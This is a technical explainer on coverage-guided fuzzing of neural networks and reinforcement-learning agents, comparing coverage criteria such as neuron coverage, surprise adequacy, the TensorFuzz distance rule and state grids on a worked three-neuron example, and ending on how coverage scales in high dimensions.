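# Coverage-guided fuzzing of machine learning systems: how state coverage is defined, and whether it helps find failures

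## How coverage-guided fuzzing works, and what changes when the target is learned

Coverage-guided fuzzing is an automated software testing method. A tool called a fuzzer makes small, usually random changes to stored test inputs, runs the software on each changed input, and keeps the inputs that make the software do something new. Fuzzing began without that last step. Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury (2017) recount in *Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain* that Barton Miller and colleagues built a random testing tool named FUZZ in the early 1990s to find out how reliable UNIX utilities were. Guided fuzzers such as American Fuzzy Lop (AFL) and libFuzzer have since found many serious bugs in ordinary programs, and AFL alone has found hundreds of high-impact vulnerabilities.

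Odena and Goodfellow (2018) applied coverage-guided fuzzing to neural networks in *TensorFuzz*, and other researchers have extended it to trained agents, such as programs that drive simulated cars. For these systems, researchers replace new lines of code with other signs of new behavior, drawn from the numbers inside the network or the situations the agent gets into. They disagree about whether a search guided by these signs finds more failures than random testing, which chooses inputs without feedback from earlier tests.

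### The loop on a small program

Take a program that reads two characters and contains two branches, one inside the other:

```
if the first character is 'b':
    if the second character is 'a':
        crash
```

The fuzzer starts with a corpus, the pool of inputs it mutates. Suppose the corpus holds a single seed, the string "hi". Each round goes as follows.

1. The fuzzer chooses an input from the corpus.
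2. It mutates the input. Here it picks one of the two positions at random and writes one of 256 possible characters there.
3. It runs the program on the mutant and records which branches the program takes.
4. It applies the oracle, the rule that decides whether a run counts as a failure. Here the rule is simply whether the program crashed. Crashing inputs go on a separate list.
5. If the mutant did not crash but took a branch that no earlier input took, the fuzzer adds it to the corpus. Otherwise it throws the mutant away.

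Most mutants of "hi", such as "hq" and "zi", fail the first condition just as "hi" did, so the fuzzer discards them. About one mutant in 512 is "bi" (a one-in-two chance of picking the first position, times a one-in-256 chance of picking the right letter). "bi" does not crash the program, but it enters the first branch, so the fuzzer keeps it. Mutating "bi" produces the crashing input "ba" with the same odds. A fuzzer that always mutates the newest input in its corpus therefore needs about 512 + 512 = 1,024 runs on average, compared with 256 × 256 = 65,536 for drawing both characters at random. A fuzzer that kept mutating "hi" and saved no mutants would never find the crash, because no single change turns "hi" into "ba".

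When a fuzzer keeps a partial match such as "bi", the expected number of attempts is the sum of those needed for each condition rather than their product, so its advantage over random testing grows with each added condition. Böhme and colleagues give the example of a program with four nested conditions that crashes only on the input "bad!". Random strings take about 4 billion attempts to trigger the crash. A fuzzer that keeps each partial match takes about 256,000 if it generates a fixed 65,536 mutants from every stored input, and about 4,000 if it generates only as many as it needs.

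This example suits the method, though, because the program checks one character at a time and each check has its own branch. If the program compared all four characters in one step, "bad?" would take the same branch as "hill", so the fuzzer would discard it and the search would again be random. Coverage helps to the extent that new coverage is a step toward a failure.

Practical fuzzers track slightly more than branches. AFL records edges, or jumps from one block of code to another, and counts how often each occurs in coarse buckets (1, 2, 3, 4–7, 8–15 and so on). It therefore ignores a loop going from 47 runs to 48 but treats a block going from one run to two as new behavior. AFL++'s *Technical Details*, a somewhat outdated description from the project that continues AFL, puts the number of discoverable branch points in a typical target at 2,000 to 10,000. It also reports a comparison on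 GNU patch, a utility that applies edits to text files. Starting from a dummy text file, blind fuzzing reached 265 edges, fuzzing guided by edge coverage reached 2,070, and AFL's full scheme with hit counts reached 2,597, for a comparable number of runs.

That is a large gain in coverage, but a second session on the same page found almost no crashes. It started from a valid patch file and used only simple sequential mutations. Blind fuzzing reached 1,409 edges and found no crashes, fuzzing with edge coverage reached 1,734 and also found none, and the full scheme reached 2,040 and found one.

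### Why the same signal says little about a neural network

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies them by weights, adds them up and applies a simple function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation. The first layer receives the input as a list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image, and the last layer produces the answer, such as a score for each class the image might belong to. Training sets the weights. The programmer writes only the code that performs these calculations, which is the same whatever the network has learned.

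The code that runs is also the same whatever the input is. Odena and Goodfellow explain that many of the software's branches depend on the sizes of the matrices, which are set by the network's architecture and hardly at all by the values in a particular input. A network often executes the same lines in the same order for a photograph of a cat as for one of a truck, and only the numbers differ. A fuzzer that tracked code coverage would find new coverage on its first run and almost none afterwards, so its corpus would stop growing and the loop above would amount to random mutation of the seeds.

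*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) measured code coverage on fifteen neural networks that recognised digits, classified photographs, steered cars or detected malware. For each network, ten randomly picked test inputs executed every line of the Python code. The same inputs pushed no more than about a third of the neurons in any network above an activation threshold of 0.75, and only 0.3% to 1.5% in the three photograph classifiers. The paper calls this share neuron coverage and concludes that it measures thoroughness much better than code coverage does. The results show that code coverage cannot separate a good test set from a poor one, but they don't show that neuron coverage can, because a measure can be hard to maximise and still be unrelated to failures.

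The obvious substitute is to treat the activations as the program's state and look for new states there. This has the opposite problem, because the activations are a long list of real numbers and nearly every input produces a list that no earlier input produced. A fuzzer that counted each list as new would keep almost every input, which gives the search no more direction than keeping none. A compiler can enumerate the finite set of edges in code, but somebody has to decide how much activations must differ to count as a new state.

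### Agents, and the two kinds of state

An agent acts repeatedly and sees the result of each action before choosing the next, whereas a classifier answers only once. The standard model of this is a Markov decision process, which *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) defines with five parts, (S, A, P, R, γ). S is the set of states the agent can observe, and A is the set of actions it can take. P gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. R is the reward the agent receives, and γ is a discount factor that weights immediate rewards against future ones. The agent's policy, π, is the trained rule it uses to choose an action in each state, and in this literature it is usually a neural network.

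A test run starts in a state s₀. The policy picks an action a₀, the environment moves to a state s₁ with probability P(s₁ | s₀, a₀), the policy picks a₁, and so on until the run ends. The sequence s₀, s₁, s₂, … is the trajectory.

The fuzzer normally mutates only the starting conditions of a simulation. In MountainCar, a toy problem in which a weak engine must rock a car out of a valley, Kang and colleagues let the fuzzers change the car's starting position. In BipedalWalker, where a two-legged robot crosses rough ground, the input is 15 numbers that include a description of the terrain. In the driving simulator CARLA, the input is 66 numbers for the route, the weather, the car and the other vehicles, and the fuzzers mutate 63 of them. The policy and the environment together determine everything after the start. A tiny change to the first state can therefore lead to an entirely different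 trajectory or to the same one, and the only way to find out is to run hundreds of simulated steps.

"State" here can mean either the model's internal activations or the environment around the agent, such as positions, speeds and weather. Fuzzers exist for both. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) describes MDPFuzz, which fits a statistical model to estimate how new the visited states are. DRLFuzz and STARLA instead use the agent's own network, in particular its estimates of how much future reward each action will bring.

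A test can add a lot to environment coverage and little to internal coverage, or the reverse. A car may reach a junction it has never visited while its network responds much as it did at a hundred other junctions. Two nearly identical scenes, one just before the point where the policy brakes and one just after, may produce quite different activations. A simulator can also report things the agent cannot see, such as a pedestrian behind a parked van, although no activation depends on them yet. Evidence that one kind of coverage finds failures is therefore weak evidence that the other does. Measuring internal coverage also requires access to the network, while measuring environment coverage requires only access to the simulator.

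### What counts as a failure

The small program above crashed, which is an unusually easy failure to recognize. Groce, Alipour and Gopinath (2014), in *Coverage and Its Discontents*, describe the oracle problem: detecting a crash or an endless loop is trivial, but deciding whether a program has computed the right result can be very difficult and sometimes requires a human. Failures in learned systems are almost all of the difficult kind. A classifier that mistakes a bus for an ostrich returns its answer in the same format and at the same speed as one that identifies the bus correctly.

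For a classifier, a failure is an output that differs from the correct one, which Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) call an inference error in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*. Detecting one requires knowing the correct output, but the thousands of mutants a fuzzer makes don't come with labels as a dataset's test images do. One solution is to keep each mutation so small that the original label should still hold. Another is to compare networks. Pei and colleagues run several networks trained for the same task and flag any input on which they disagree. If one driving network steers left where the others steer right, one of them is probably wrong. Odena and Goodfellow compare a network with a copy of itself that stores its numbers at lower precision.

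Comparing networks does not reveal mistakes they share, because their outputs agree. Pei and colleagues trained two digit classifiers on data that differed by a single image out of 60,000, and their tool reached its limit of 1,000 iterations without finding a disagreement. Presumably both classifiers misread some digits, but the same ones. The closest thing to a crash in a network is a numerical error, when a calculation returns "not a number" instead of a value. Checking for these errors finds faulty arithmetic but not wrong predictions.

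Language models are harder still, because a prompt usually has many acceptable continuations. For a small model trained on Shakespeare, Odena and Goodfellow wrote two rules that forbid repeating a word too many times in a row and producing any word on a blacklist. A program can check both rules quickly, but neither tests whether the text is true or sensible, so a fuzzer using them can find only the failures that someone thought to forbid.

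When the target is an agent, a simulator can detect failures such as collisions automatically. Kang and colleagues count a MountainCar run as a failure if the car has not climbed out within 200 steps, a BipedalWalker run if the robot falls within 300, and a CARLA run if the car collides or has not arrived within 200. These rules assume that success was possible, but a fuzzer that can place vehicles freely may create a collision that no driver could avoid, which reveals nothing about the policy. Testers therefore ask for valid inputs, on which correct behaviour is defined and achievable. Kang and colleagues check this with a second, independently trained policy, and accept a failure only if the second policy completes the same task. This cautious filter also discards situations where both policies fail but a better driver could have succeeded, and those may well be the ones a tester would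 most like to see.

In the usual terminology, a fault is a defect and a failure is one run in which it shows, so a single fault can cause any number of valid failures. A developer can trace a crash in ordinary software to a line of code and repair it, but a neural network has no such line. Pei and colleagues note that tiny changes to one failing image can produce any number of further failing images with the same cause. A raw count of failures can therefore make a fuzzer look more effective than it is when it has found only one weak spot.

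### Guiding, scoring and stopping

The fuzzing loop uses coverage only to decide which inputs to keep. Testers also use it to score a finished test set and to decide when they have tested enough. Zhu, Hall and May (1997), in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, define these uses in a common formal framework. A coverage criterion can be a function C(p, s, t) that takes a program p, its specification s and a test set t and returns a number between 0 and 1. Testers can turn this score into a stopping rule by choosing a threshold r and ending testing when C(p, s, t) ≥ r. While the score is below r, they can use the missing coverage to decide what kind of test to add next.

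Evidence that coverage works for one use does not show that it works for another, though researchers move easily between uses, perhaps because the conversion is simple on paper. For scoring, coverage is useful if test sets with higher coverage tend to detect more faults. Groce and colleagues point out that this tendency need not be strong. With a rank correlation of 0.30 (Kendall's τ), the better-covered of two test sets is roughly twice as likely to detect more faults as to detect fewer. They add that the correlation must not come from something simpler, especially size. A larger test set covers more and finds more faults merely because it is larger, and size can be measured by counting tests, without measuring coverage.

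It Will Never Work in Theory's *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2021) presents a study of 31,000 test suites for five large Java programs, which found only a low to moderate correlation between coverage and effectiveness after accounting for suite size. In the study, effectiveness meant detecting seeded faults, which are small defects that researchers deliberately put into the code. Groce and colleagues warn that such faults are spread evenly over a program, so suites that execute more lines tend to detect more of them, and the link between coverage and real faults could be weaker.

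Whether coverage guides a fuzzer well is a separate question from whether it scores tests well. In the two-branch program, "bi" adds coverage but detects nothing, so its coverage is worthless as a score, yet the fuzzer does not reach the crash without it. Coverage could also correlate with the number of failures across finished test sets while a fuzzer that computes it after every run gains nothing and loses time. Testing whether coverage works as a guide requires running the same fuzzer with and without the coverage signal on the same budget.

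Deciding when to stop testing is the most demanding use of coverage, because it requires a claim about failures that nobody has found. Zhu and colleagues relate that researchers in the 1970s hoped for criteria under which passing every test would imply a correct program, but soon recognised that no computable criterion meets the requirements. Conventional fuzzers mostly avoid making such a claim. The loop that Böhme and colleagues describe ends when time runs out or someone aborts it. For learned models, Guo and colleagues list reaching a preset coverage threshold among the usual stopping conditions. They also identify the assumption behind coverage-guided generation, that greater coverage goes with a greater chance of uncovering errors. Even where that assumption holds, a tester cannot infer from it how many errors remain at the threshold.

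## How activations and agent states are turned into coverage

Because activations and agent states almost never repeat exactly, every coverage criterion has to ignore some of the differences between them. Guo and colleagues surveyed 89 papers on coverage-guided testing and found that about 87% of the proposed criteria use the network's internal state, while the rest use only inputs and outputs. The criteria vary in which differences they ignore, and even a very small network can show how much that choice matters.

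### An example with three neurons

The invented network takes two numbers, a and b. Neuron A outputs a if a is positive and 0 otherwise, and neuron B does the same with b. This rule, called ReLU, is the most common activation function. Neuron C, in the next layer, computes A − B and applies the same rule. The network outputs "yes" if C is positive and "no" otherwise.

Suppose the training data consisted of two inputs, (1, 0) for "yes" and (0, 1) for "no". Each of the three neurons then ranged from 0 to 1 in training. A tester runs four tests:

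| Test | Input (a, b) | A | B | C | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | (0.9, 0.2) | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | yes |
| x₂ | (0.8, −0.1) | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | yes |
| x₃ | (0.3, 0.6) | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | no |
| x₄ | (1.4, 0.3) | 1.4 | 0.3 | 1.1 | yes |

A person looking at this table would probably call x₂ a near copy of x₁. They might keep x₃ because it is the only "no", and x₄ because it pushes the activations of two neurons outside their training range.

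### One neuron at a time

Neuron coverage, as Pei and colleagues define it, is the following share for a set of neurons N, a set of tests T and a threshold t:

NC(T) = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for some x ∈ T}| / |N|

(The formula in their paper has "for all x", but their definition in words requires "for some x".) With t = 0, x₁ alone activates all three neurons, so coverage is 100% and a fuzzer would discard the other three tests. With t = 0.75, x₁ activates only A, x₂ adds C, and nothing activates B, so coverage is 2/3.

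Neuron coverage saturates in the same way in real networks. In *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018) found that 25 randomly selected test images bring coverage close to 100% in a classifier for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Odena and Goodfellow cite this result. Sun, Huang and colleagues count a neuron as covered when its output is positive. Pei and colleagues used a threshold of 0.75, which explains why they reported such low figures for ten images. A higher threshold delays saturation, but there is no obvious reason to treat an output of 0.76 as a different behavior from 0.74.

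*DeepGauge* (2018) replaces the single threshold with many. The tester first runs the training data and records the lowest and highest output of each neuron. k-multisection neuron coverage divides that range into k equal sections and counts how many of them the tests reach:

KMNC(T, k) = (total number of sections reached, over all neurons) / (k × |N|)

With k = 4, each neuron in the example has sections 0–0.25, 0.25–0.5, 0.5–0.75 and 0.75–1. The four tests reach two sections of A, three of B and three of C, or 8 out of 12. Every test reaches at least one new section, so a fuzzer would keep all four, including the near copy.

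The score depends heavily on k. *DeepGauge* used values of 1,000 and 10,000. With k = 1,000, the same four tests reach 10 of 3,000 sections, or 0.3%. A test can reach at most one section per neuron, so full coverage needs at least k tests, however varied they are. ResNet-50, an image classifier in the paper, has 94,059 neurons, which gives about 94 million sections at k = 1,000.

The measure also cannot rank individual tests. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) point out in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* that a single input covers exactly 1/k of the sections if all its activations stay within the training ranges, and less otherwise. In the example, x₁, x₂ and x₃ each reach 3 of the 12 sections. The unusual test, x₄, reaches only one because its values for A and C lie outside the ranges.

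*DeepGauge* defines two further criteria for such values. Neuron boundary coverage gives each neuron two targets, one above its training maximum and one below its training minimum, and reports the share of targets reached. Strong neuron activation coverage uses only the upper targets. In the example, x₄ pushes A and C above their training maxima, so boundary coverage is 2/6 and strong activation coverage is 2/3. Boundary coverage cannot reach 100% here because all three neurons already output zero in training, and a ReLU neuron cannot output less than zero.

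Top-k neuron coverage ignores the size of an output and looks at its rank. It counts the neurons that have been among the k most active in their layer for at least one test:

TKNC(T, k) = |{n ∈ N : n is in the top k of its layer for some x ∈ T}| / |N|

With k = 1, A has the highest activation in the first layer for x₁, x₂ and x₄, and B has the highest for x₃. C is always first because it is alone in its layer. Coverage is 3/3, and only x₁ and x₃ add to it. A related measure counts distinct patterns, which are combinations of the top neurons across all layers. The four tests produce two patterns, A with C and B with C. A large network has a huge number of possible patterns, so testers report a count instead of a percentage.

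### Pairs of neurons

Sun and colleagues adapted a criterion from avionics software to check whether one neuron affects another, which none of the criteria above does. Guidance for the most critical aircraft code calls for modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome independently of the others. Sun and colleagues treat the neurons in one layer as the conditions and each neuron in the next layer as a decision. They also allow groups of neurons in place of single ones.

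Their basic version is sign-sign coverage. A neuron's sign is positive if ReLU lets its value through and negative if ReLU blocks it. Two tests cover the pair (i, j), with i in one layer and j in the next, if

- the sign of i differs between the two tests,
- every other neuron in i's layer keeps its sign, and
- the sign of j differs.

In the example, x₂ and x₃ cover the pair (B, C). From x₂ to x₃, B switches on and C switches off, while A stays on. No test switches A off, so the pair (A, C) remains uncovered and the score is 1/2.

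Sign-sign coverage is stricter than neuron coverage at threshold zero. Sun and colleagues prove that any test set with full sign-sign coverage also has full neuron coverage, and the example shows that the reverse is not true. But sign-sign coverage misses some changes that matter. Between x₁ and x₃, A falls from 0.9 to 0.3 and B rises from 0.2 to 0.6, which flips the answer from "yes" to "no" without changing the sign of either. Three variants (value-sign, sign-value and value-value) catch such cases by counting a large enough change in value at i, at j or at both. The tester decides what counts as large enough. Sun and colleagues required a growth factor of two in one variant and five in another, and admit that such choices are experimental.

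Pair criteria are awkward to use in a fuzzer. Two fully connected layers of 100 neurons each have 10,000 pairs, and a random mutation seldom switches exactly one neuron in a layer. Sun and colleagues therefore computed suitable inputs with a linear-programming solver, and reached between 87% and 100% sign-sign coverage on ten small digit classifiers. A fuzzer that keeps only inputs with new coverage would also discard x₂, because it covers no pair with x₁, and would then have nothing to compare x₃ with.

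### Distance from the training data

Kim and colleagues argue that a network is more likely to err on unfamiliar inputs, so coverage should measure how far a test departs from the training data. They call this distance surprise and compute it from the activation trace, the list of outputs of all the neurons or of one chosen layer.

One version, based on likelihood, places a smooth bump (a Gaussian kernel) on each training trace and averages the bumps into an estimated density f. It defines surprise as −log f(x), so traces in sparser regions score higher. To reduce computation, Kim and colleagues use one layer and drop neurons whose outputs hardly vary.

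The other version, for classifiers, is a ratio of two distances:

DSA(x) = dist_a / dist_b

Here dist_a is the distance from x to the nearest training trace of the class the network predicts for x, and dist_b is the distance from that training trace to the nearest trace of any other class. Dividing dist_a by dist_b makes the same distance count for more where two classes lie close together.

The example has one training trace per class, (1, 0, 1) for "yes" and (0, 1, 0) for "no", and the two traces are √3 ≈ 1.73 apart. The surprise of x₁ is 0.37 / 1.73 = 0.22. It is 0.16 for x₂ and 0.29 for both x₃ and x₄.

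Surprise coverage divides the range from 0 to an upper bound U into n equal buckets and reports the share of buckets that contain at least one test. With U = 1 and four buckets, x₁ and x₂ fall into the first, x₃ and x₄ fall into the second, and coverage is 2/4. With U = 2, all four tests fall into the first bucket and coverage is 1/4. A bound is necessary because surprise has no maximum. Kim and colleagues note that an extremely surprising input may be irrelevant, such as a photograph of a traffic sign given to an animal classifier.

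Surprise is a single number for each test, so each test falls in one bucket. This makes surprise easy to interpret, but it puts x₃ and x₄ in the same bucket even though they have different answers and quite different activations. A fuzzer guided by surprise would keep x₃ and drop x₄ because x₃ had already covered that bucket.

### Paths through the network

Neuron path coverage is meant to exclude neurons that don't affect the answer. *NPC* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) starts with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the predicted class's score among the neurons of the previous layer according to their contributions, then repeats this layer by layer back to the input. The shares in each layer add up to the original score. For x₁, the score C = 0.7 splits into +0.9 for A and −0.2 for B.

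In each layer, the critical decision path then includes the most relevant neurons with positive shares, just enough of them for their shares to add up to more than a fraction α of the score. With α = 0.8, A alone is enough for x₁, so the path through the first layer is {A}.

Xie and colleagues extract such a path for every training input. Within each class they sort the paths into k clusters, and they merge each cluster into one abstract path containing the neurons that appear in more than a fraction β of its members. They compare a new test with the abstract paths of its predicted class in one of two ways:

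- Structural path coverage measures overlap. In each layer it divides the number of neurons that both paths contain by the number that at least one of them contains, and sorts the result into m buckets.
- Activation path coverage measures how far the outputs of the neurons on the abstract path differ from those of the most similar training input, and sorts that distance into buckets up to a bound U.

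The total number of buckets is classes × clusters × layers × m. For the "yes" class in the example, the one training path is {A}, and x₁, x₂ and x₄ all follow it exactly. They share the top bucket, so structural coverage for that layer and class is 1/4 with four buckets. By activation, A differs from its training value of 1 by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. With U = 1 that fills two buckets and separates x₄ from the others. (The example has no separate score for "no", so x₃ has no path.)

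To check that the paths matter, Xie and colleagues set the outputs of the neurons on them to zero. In one classifier of small photographs, with α = 0.9, the paths contained on average 18% of the neurons in a layer. Setting these to zero changed every prediction, while setting all the others to zero changed 0.1% of predictions. In a network trained on ten classes of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, the paths contained 66% of the neurons, and setting the rest to zero still changed 13% of predictions. Paths that wide must overlap heavily between inputs, which leaves fewer differences for coverage to measure.

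### The TensorFuzz rule

Odena and Goodfellow needed a coverage criterion for a fuzzer rather than for scoring a test set. They said it should recognise when the network is in a new state, be fast, and work on any architecture without special engineering. It should also be hard to exhaust and reward partial progress, so that continued fuzzing keeps producing results.

They think earlier criteria each missed at least one of these. Neuron coverage is too easy to exhaust, as the 25 images showed. The pair criteria assume ReLU neurons in neat layers, need changes to work on convolutional networks, and have no obvious extension to attention, which is central to today's language models. They also say that a few examples can exhaust boundary coverage because it treats neurons independently. This objection is hard to accept, since ordinary inputs rarely push a neuron outside its training range.

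Their own rule keeps the activation vector of every input in the corpus. Write v(x) for the vector of a new input x. The fuzzer finds the nearest stored vector and adds x to the corpus if that neighbour is farther away than a chosen distance L:

keep x if min ‖v(x) − v(c)‖ > L, taken over all c in the corpus

The distance is Euclidean, and the software finds the nearest neighbour with a fast approximate search. The vector need not cover the whole network. Odena and Goodfellow often got good results from the logits alone, which are the final scores before conversion to probabilities, or from the layer before them. For a language model that reads text character by character, they used its internal memory after it had read the prompt.

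In the example x₂ lies 0.24 from x₁. x₃ lies 1.00 from its nearest neighbour among the earlier tests, and x₄ lies 0.65 from its own, which in both cases is x₁. If the tests arrive in order, the corpus depends on L as follows:

- With L = 0.1, the fuzzer keeps all four.
- With L = 0.5, it drops only x₂.
- With L = 1.2, it keeps only x₁.

When L is too small, the corpus fills with near copies. The fuzzer uses its mutations on them, and each search for a neighbour takes longer. When L is too large, the corpus never grows beyond the seeds, and the fuzzer cannot build on a partial success as it did with "bi" in the two-branch program. The right L also differs between networks. For example, multiplying a ReLU layer's incoming weights and biases by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves every output unchanged but makes distances in that layer ten times larger.

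The order in which inputs arrive also matters. With L = 0.7, the order x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ leaves x₁ and x₃ in the corpus. If x₂ comes before x₁, the fuzzer keeps x₂, x₃ and x₄, because x₄ is 0.73 from x₂. The rule produces a count of stored vectors, not a percentage, because there is no total to divide by. The lack of a percentage doesn't hinder the search, but it leaves the tester without a natural stopping point.

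The criteria give these results for the same four tests:

| Criterion | Score for all four tests | Tests that add coverage, in order |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, t = 0 | 3/3 | x₁ |
| Neuron coverage, t = 0.75 | 2/3 | x₁, x₂ |
| k-multisection, k = 4 | 8/12 | x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ |
| Boundary | 2/6 | x₄ |
| Strong activation | 2/3 | x₄ |
| Top-1 | 3/3 | x₁, x₃ |
| Sign-sign pairs | 1/2 | x₃ (if x₂ is still stored) |
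| Distance-based surprise, U = 1 | 2/4 | x₁, x₃ |
| Structural path, "yes" only | 1/4 | x₁ |
| Activation path, "yes" only | 2/4 | x₁, x₄ |
| TensorFuzz rule, L = 0.5 | 3 vectors stored | x₁, x₃, x₄ |

Whether a test counts as new depends on the coverage criterion. Many criteria exist beyond those described here. NeuraL Coverage (NLC), for instance, scores a test set by the variances and correlations of the activations it produces, without dividing them into bins.

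### States of an agent

For agents, Guo and colleagues describe criteria that accumulate neuron coverage over all the steps of a run. Other methods record the states the agent visits instead of the activations in the policy's network.

Testers usually record the states an agent visits on a grid. They divide the range of each state variable into m intervals, and each combination of intervals is a cell. With d variables there are mᵈ cells, and coverage is the share that the agent's trajectories enter. The ranges can come from the states the agent saw in training. To keep the number of cells manageable, some criteria use only combinations of two or three variables at a time, and simulator studies often build the grid from a few chosen features of the agent's behavior.

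Random-hyperplane codes are an alternative for states with many variables. The tester draws k random vectors r₁, …, r_k, each with as many entries as the state s. Each vector defines a plane through the origin, and bit j of the code records which side of the jth plane s is on. The bit is 1 if s · r_j > 0 and 0 otherwise. There are at most 2ᵏ codes, however many variables the state has.

The two methods can disagree completely. Take a state with two variables, position and velocity, each between −1 and 1. A grid with five intervals per variable has 25 cells, and the central one runs from −0.2 to 0.2 both ways. For the codes, let r₁ = (1, 2) and r₂ = (2, −1). Two agents start from the same state:

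| Agent | States visited (position, velocity) | Grid cells | Codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (0.1, 0.1), (0.3, 0.3), (0.9, 0.9) | 3 | 1 (the code 11) |
| Second | (0.1, 0.1), (0.1, −0.1), (−0.1, −0.1) | 1 | 3 (the codes 11, 01, 00) |

The first agent travels far but never crosses a plane, because it moves in a straight line from the origin, while the second crosses both planes despite barely moving. *Learning from the Test* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses these codes and describes them as based on Euclidean distance. But doubling every variable leaves each sign unchanged, so the formula depends only on a state's direction from the origin.

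Delta, a tool by He and colleagues, uses the codes to compare two agents. It trains a second agent, the challenger, on records of the tested agent's runs, and looks for starting states from which the challenger earns more reward. For each start, it calculates the agents' overlap by dividing the number of codes both visit by the number the tested agent visits. A low overlap suggests the two behave differently, and Delta keeps starts whose overlap is below the corpus average. In the table above, the overlap is 1/1 if the first agent is the one being tested and 1/3 if the second is. Delta also keeps starts that lead to novel states, but it measures novelty by the prediction error of a small neural network. The statistical model in MDPFuzz is a mixture model, which gives a probability density over states instead of cells or codes.

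The same paper shows how much a grid can affect a count of distinct bugs. He and colleagues lay a grid over the starting states, with five intervals per variable (100 for MountainCar), and count the cells that contain at least one bug. With their most effective challenger, Delta found on average 3,752 bugs in MountainCar, and these fell into 58 cells. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, it found 1,739 bugs in 1,649 cells. Hopper's higher cell count doesn't show that its bugs are more varied, because the two grids divide very different sets of starting states. MountainCar starts from a random position at zero velocity, so only the position varies. Hopper starts from a set of joint angles and velocities, and five intervals for each produce so many cells that most bugs fall into separate ones.

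### Features of the input

The remaining approach measures coverage of the inputs themselves. Dividing up raw pixels is impractical, so the tester first trains a variational autoencoder, a generative model, on the training data. Its encoder compresses each image into a short list of numbers, called latent features, and its decoder reconstructs the image from them. Guo and colleagues describe two criteria of this kind, K-section Manifold Combination Coverage and Input Distribution Coverage. For both, the tester encodes each test, divides the range of each latent feature into sections, and counts which combinations of sections the tests have reached.

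Suppose an encoder for handwritten digits learned three features corresponding to slant, thickness and size, and the tester divided each into low and high. This gives 8 full combinations and 12 combinations of two features, such as low slant with high thickness. Each image covers three of these pairs, so four well-chosen images can cover all 12: (low, low, low), (low, high, high), (high, low, high) and (high, high, low). The reduction in tests is much larger with more features. Real latent features seldom have such clear meanings, and some combinations do not match any realistic image. Input Distribution Coverage therefore discards noisy features and filters out tests that do not resemble the training data.

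These criteria need no access to the tested network, so they also work for a model on someone else's server. For the same reason, a test set gets the same score whichever network it tests, and a fuzzer that uses these criteria cannot detect when a network starts responding differently within a combination it has already covered.

### What each definition requires

Almost every criterion has at least one setting that the tester must choose. Of the nearly fifty that Guo and colleagues list for ordinary feedforward networks, only boundary coverage, strong activation coverage and NLC have none. The last column of the table below shows the work each criterion adds to running the test.

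| Criterion | Access to the model | Training data | Settings | Extra work per test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | Activations | No | Threshold t | One comparison per neuron |
| k-multisection | Activations | Yes, for ranges | Number of sections k | One lookup per neuron |
| Boundary, strong activation | Activations | Yes, for ranges | None, unless the tester widens the ranges | One or two comparisons per neuron |
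| Top-k | Activations | No | k | Ranking each layer |
| Sign-change pairs | Activations and layer structure | No | Grouping of neurons; size of change for the value variants | Comparison with earlier tests, pair by pair |
| Surprise | Activations | Yes, stored traces | Layer, bound U, number of buckets | Density estimate or neighbour search over training traces |
| Neuron path | Activations and weights | Yes, stored paths | α, β, clusters, buckets; U for the activation version | Backward relevance pass and comparison with stored paths |
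| TensorFuzz rule | Activations, often only logits | No | Distance L, choice of layer | Neighbour search over a growing corpus |
| State grid | None | Only if it sets the ranges | Intervals per variable | One lookup per state visited |
| Hyperplane codes | None | No | Number of planes | One dot product per plane and state |
| Latent combinations | None | Yes, to train the encoder | Sections, size of combinations | One pass through the encoder |

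## Mathematical limits of coverage in continuous, high-dimensional spaces

The three-neuron network is so small that four tests cover a fair share of whatever the tester counts. Real networks and simulators have many more dimensions, and the number of states a criterion distinguishes grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

### Counting cells

If a state has 15 variables and each is divided into ten intervals, the resulting grid has 10¹⁵ cells. If each test lands in one cell, a million tests reach at most one cell in a billion. At a thousand tests per second, visiting every cell once would take about 32,000 years. Even if each test recorded a trajectory of 300 steps and entered a new cell at every step, a million tests would reach only 0.00003% of the grid.

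The change from easy to hopeless happens within a few dimensions:

| Variables | Cells (ten intervals each) | Share reached by a million uniform random tests |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 100% |
| 6 | 1 million | 63% |
| 7 | 10 million | 9.5% |
| 9 | 1 billion | 0.1% |
| 15 | 10¹⁵ | 0.0000001% |

A low coverage percentage does not in itself hurt a fuzzer, which only checks whether each test reaches a new cell. But in 15 dimensions, nearly every test does. Among a million uniform random tests, the expected number of pairs that share a cell is about 0.0005, so the coverage score almost certainly equals the number of tests.

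Mutants stay closer to their parents, but when there are many variables, a small change to each one still usually moves the mutant into a different cell. Suppose a mutation shifts every variable by a tenth of an interval. Each variable then has a 10% chance of crossing into the next interval, so the mutant leaves its parent's cell with probability 1 − 0.9ᵈ for d variables. That is 19% with two variables, 79% with 15 and 99.997% with 100.

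Counting only pairs of variables makes the total manageable. Fifteen variables form 105 pairs. At 100 cells per pair, that gives 10,500 cells, and each test reaches 105 of them. However, the score doesn't measure coverage of larger interactions. A failure that needs particular intervals of five variables at once occupies 1/100,000 of the space, and a tester could cover all 10,500 cells without triggering it.

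### Covering numbers

Better-shaped cells do not remove the exponential growth. Mathematicians measure the size of a space at resolution ε by its covering number, the smallest number of balls of radius ε that together contain every point. For a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, comparing volumes gives bounds on both sides:

(1/ε)ᵈ ≤ covering number ≤ (1 + 2/ε)ᵈ

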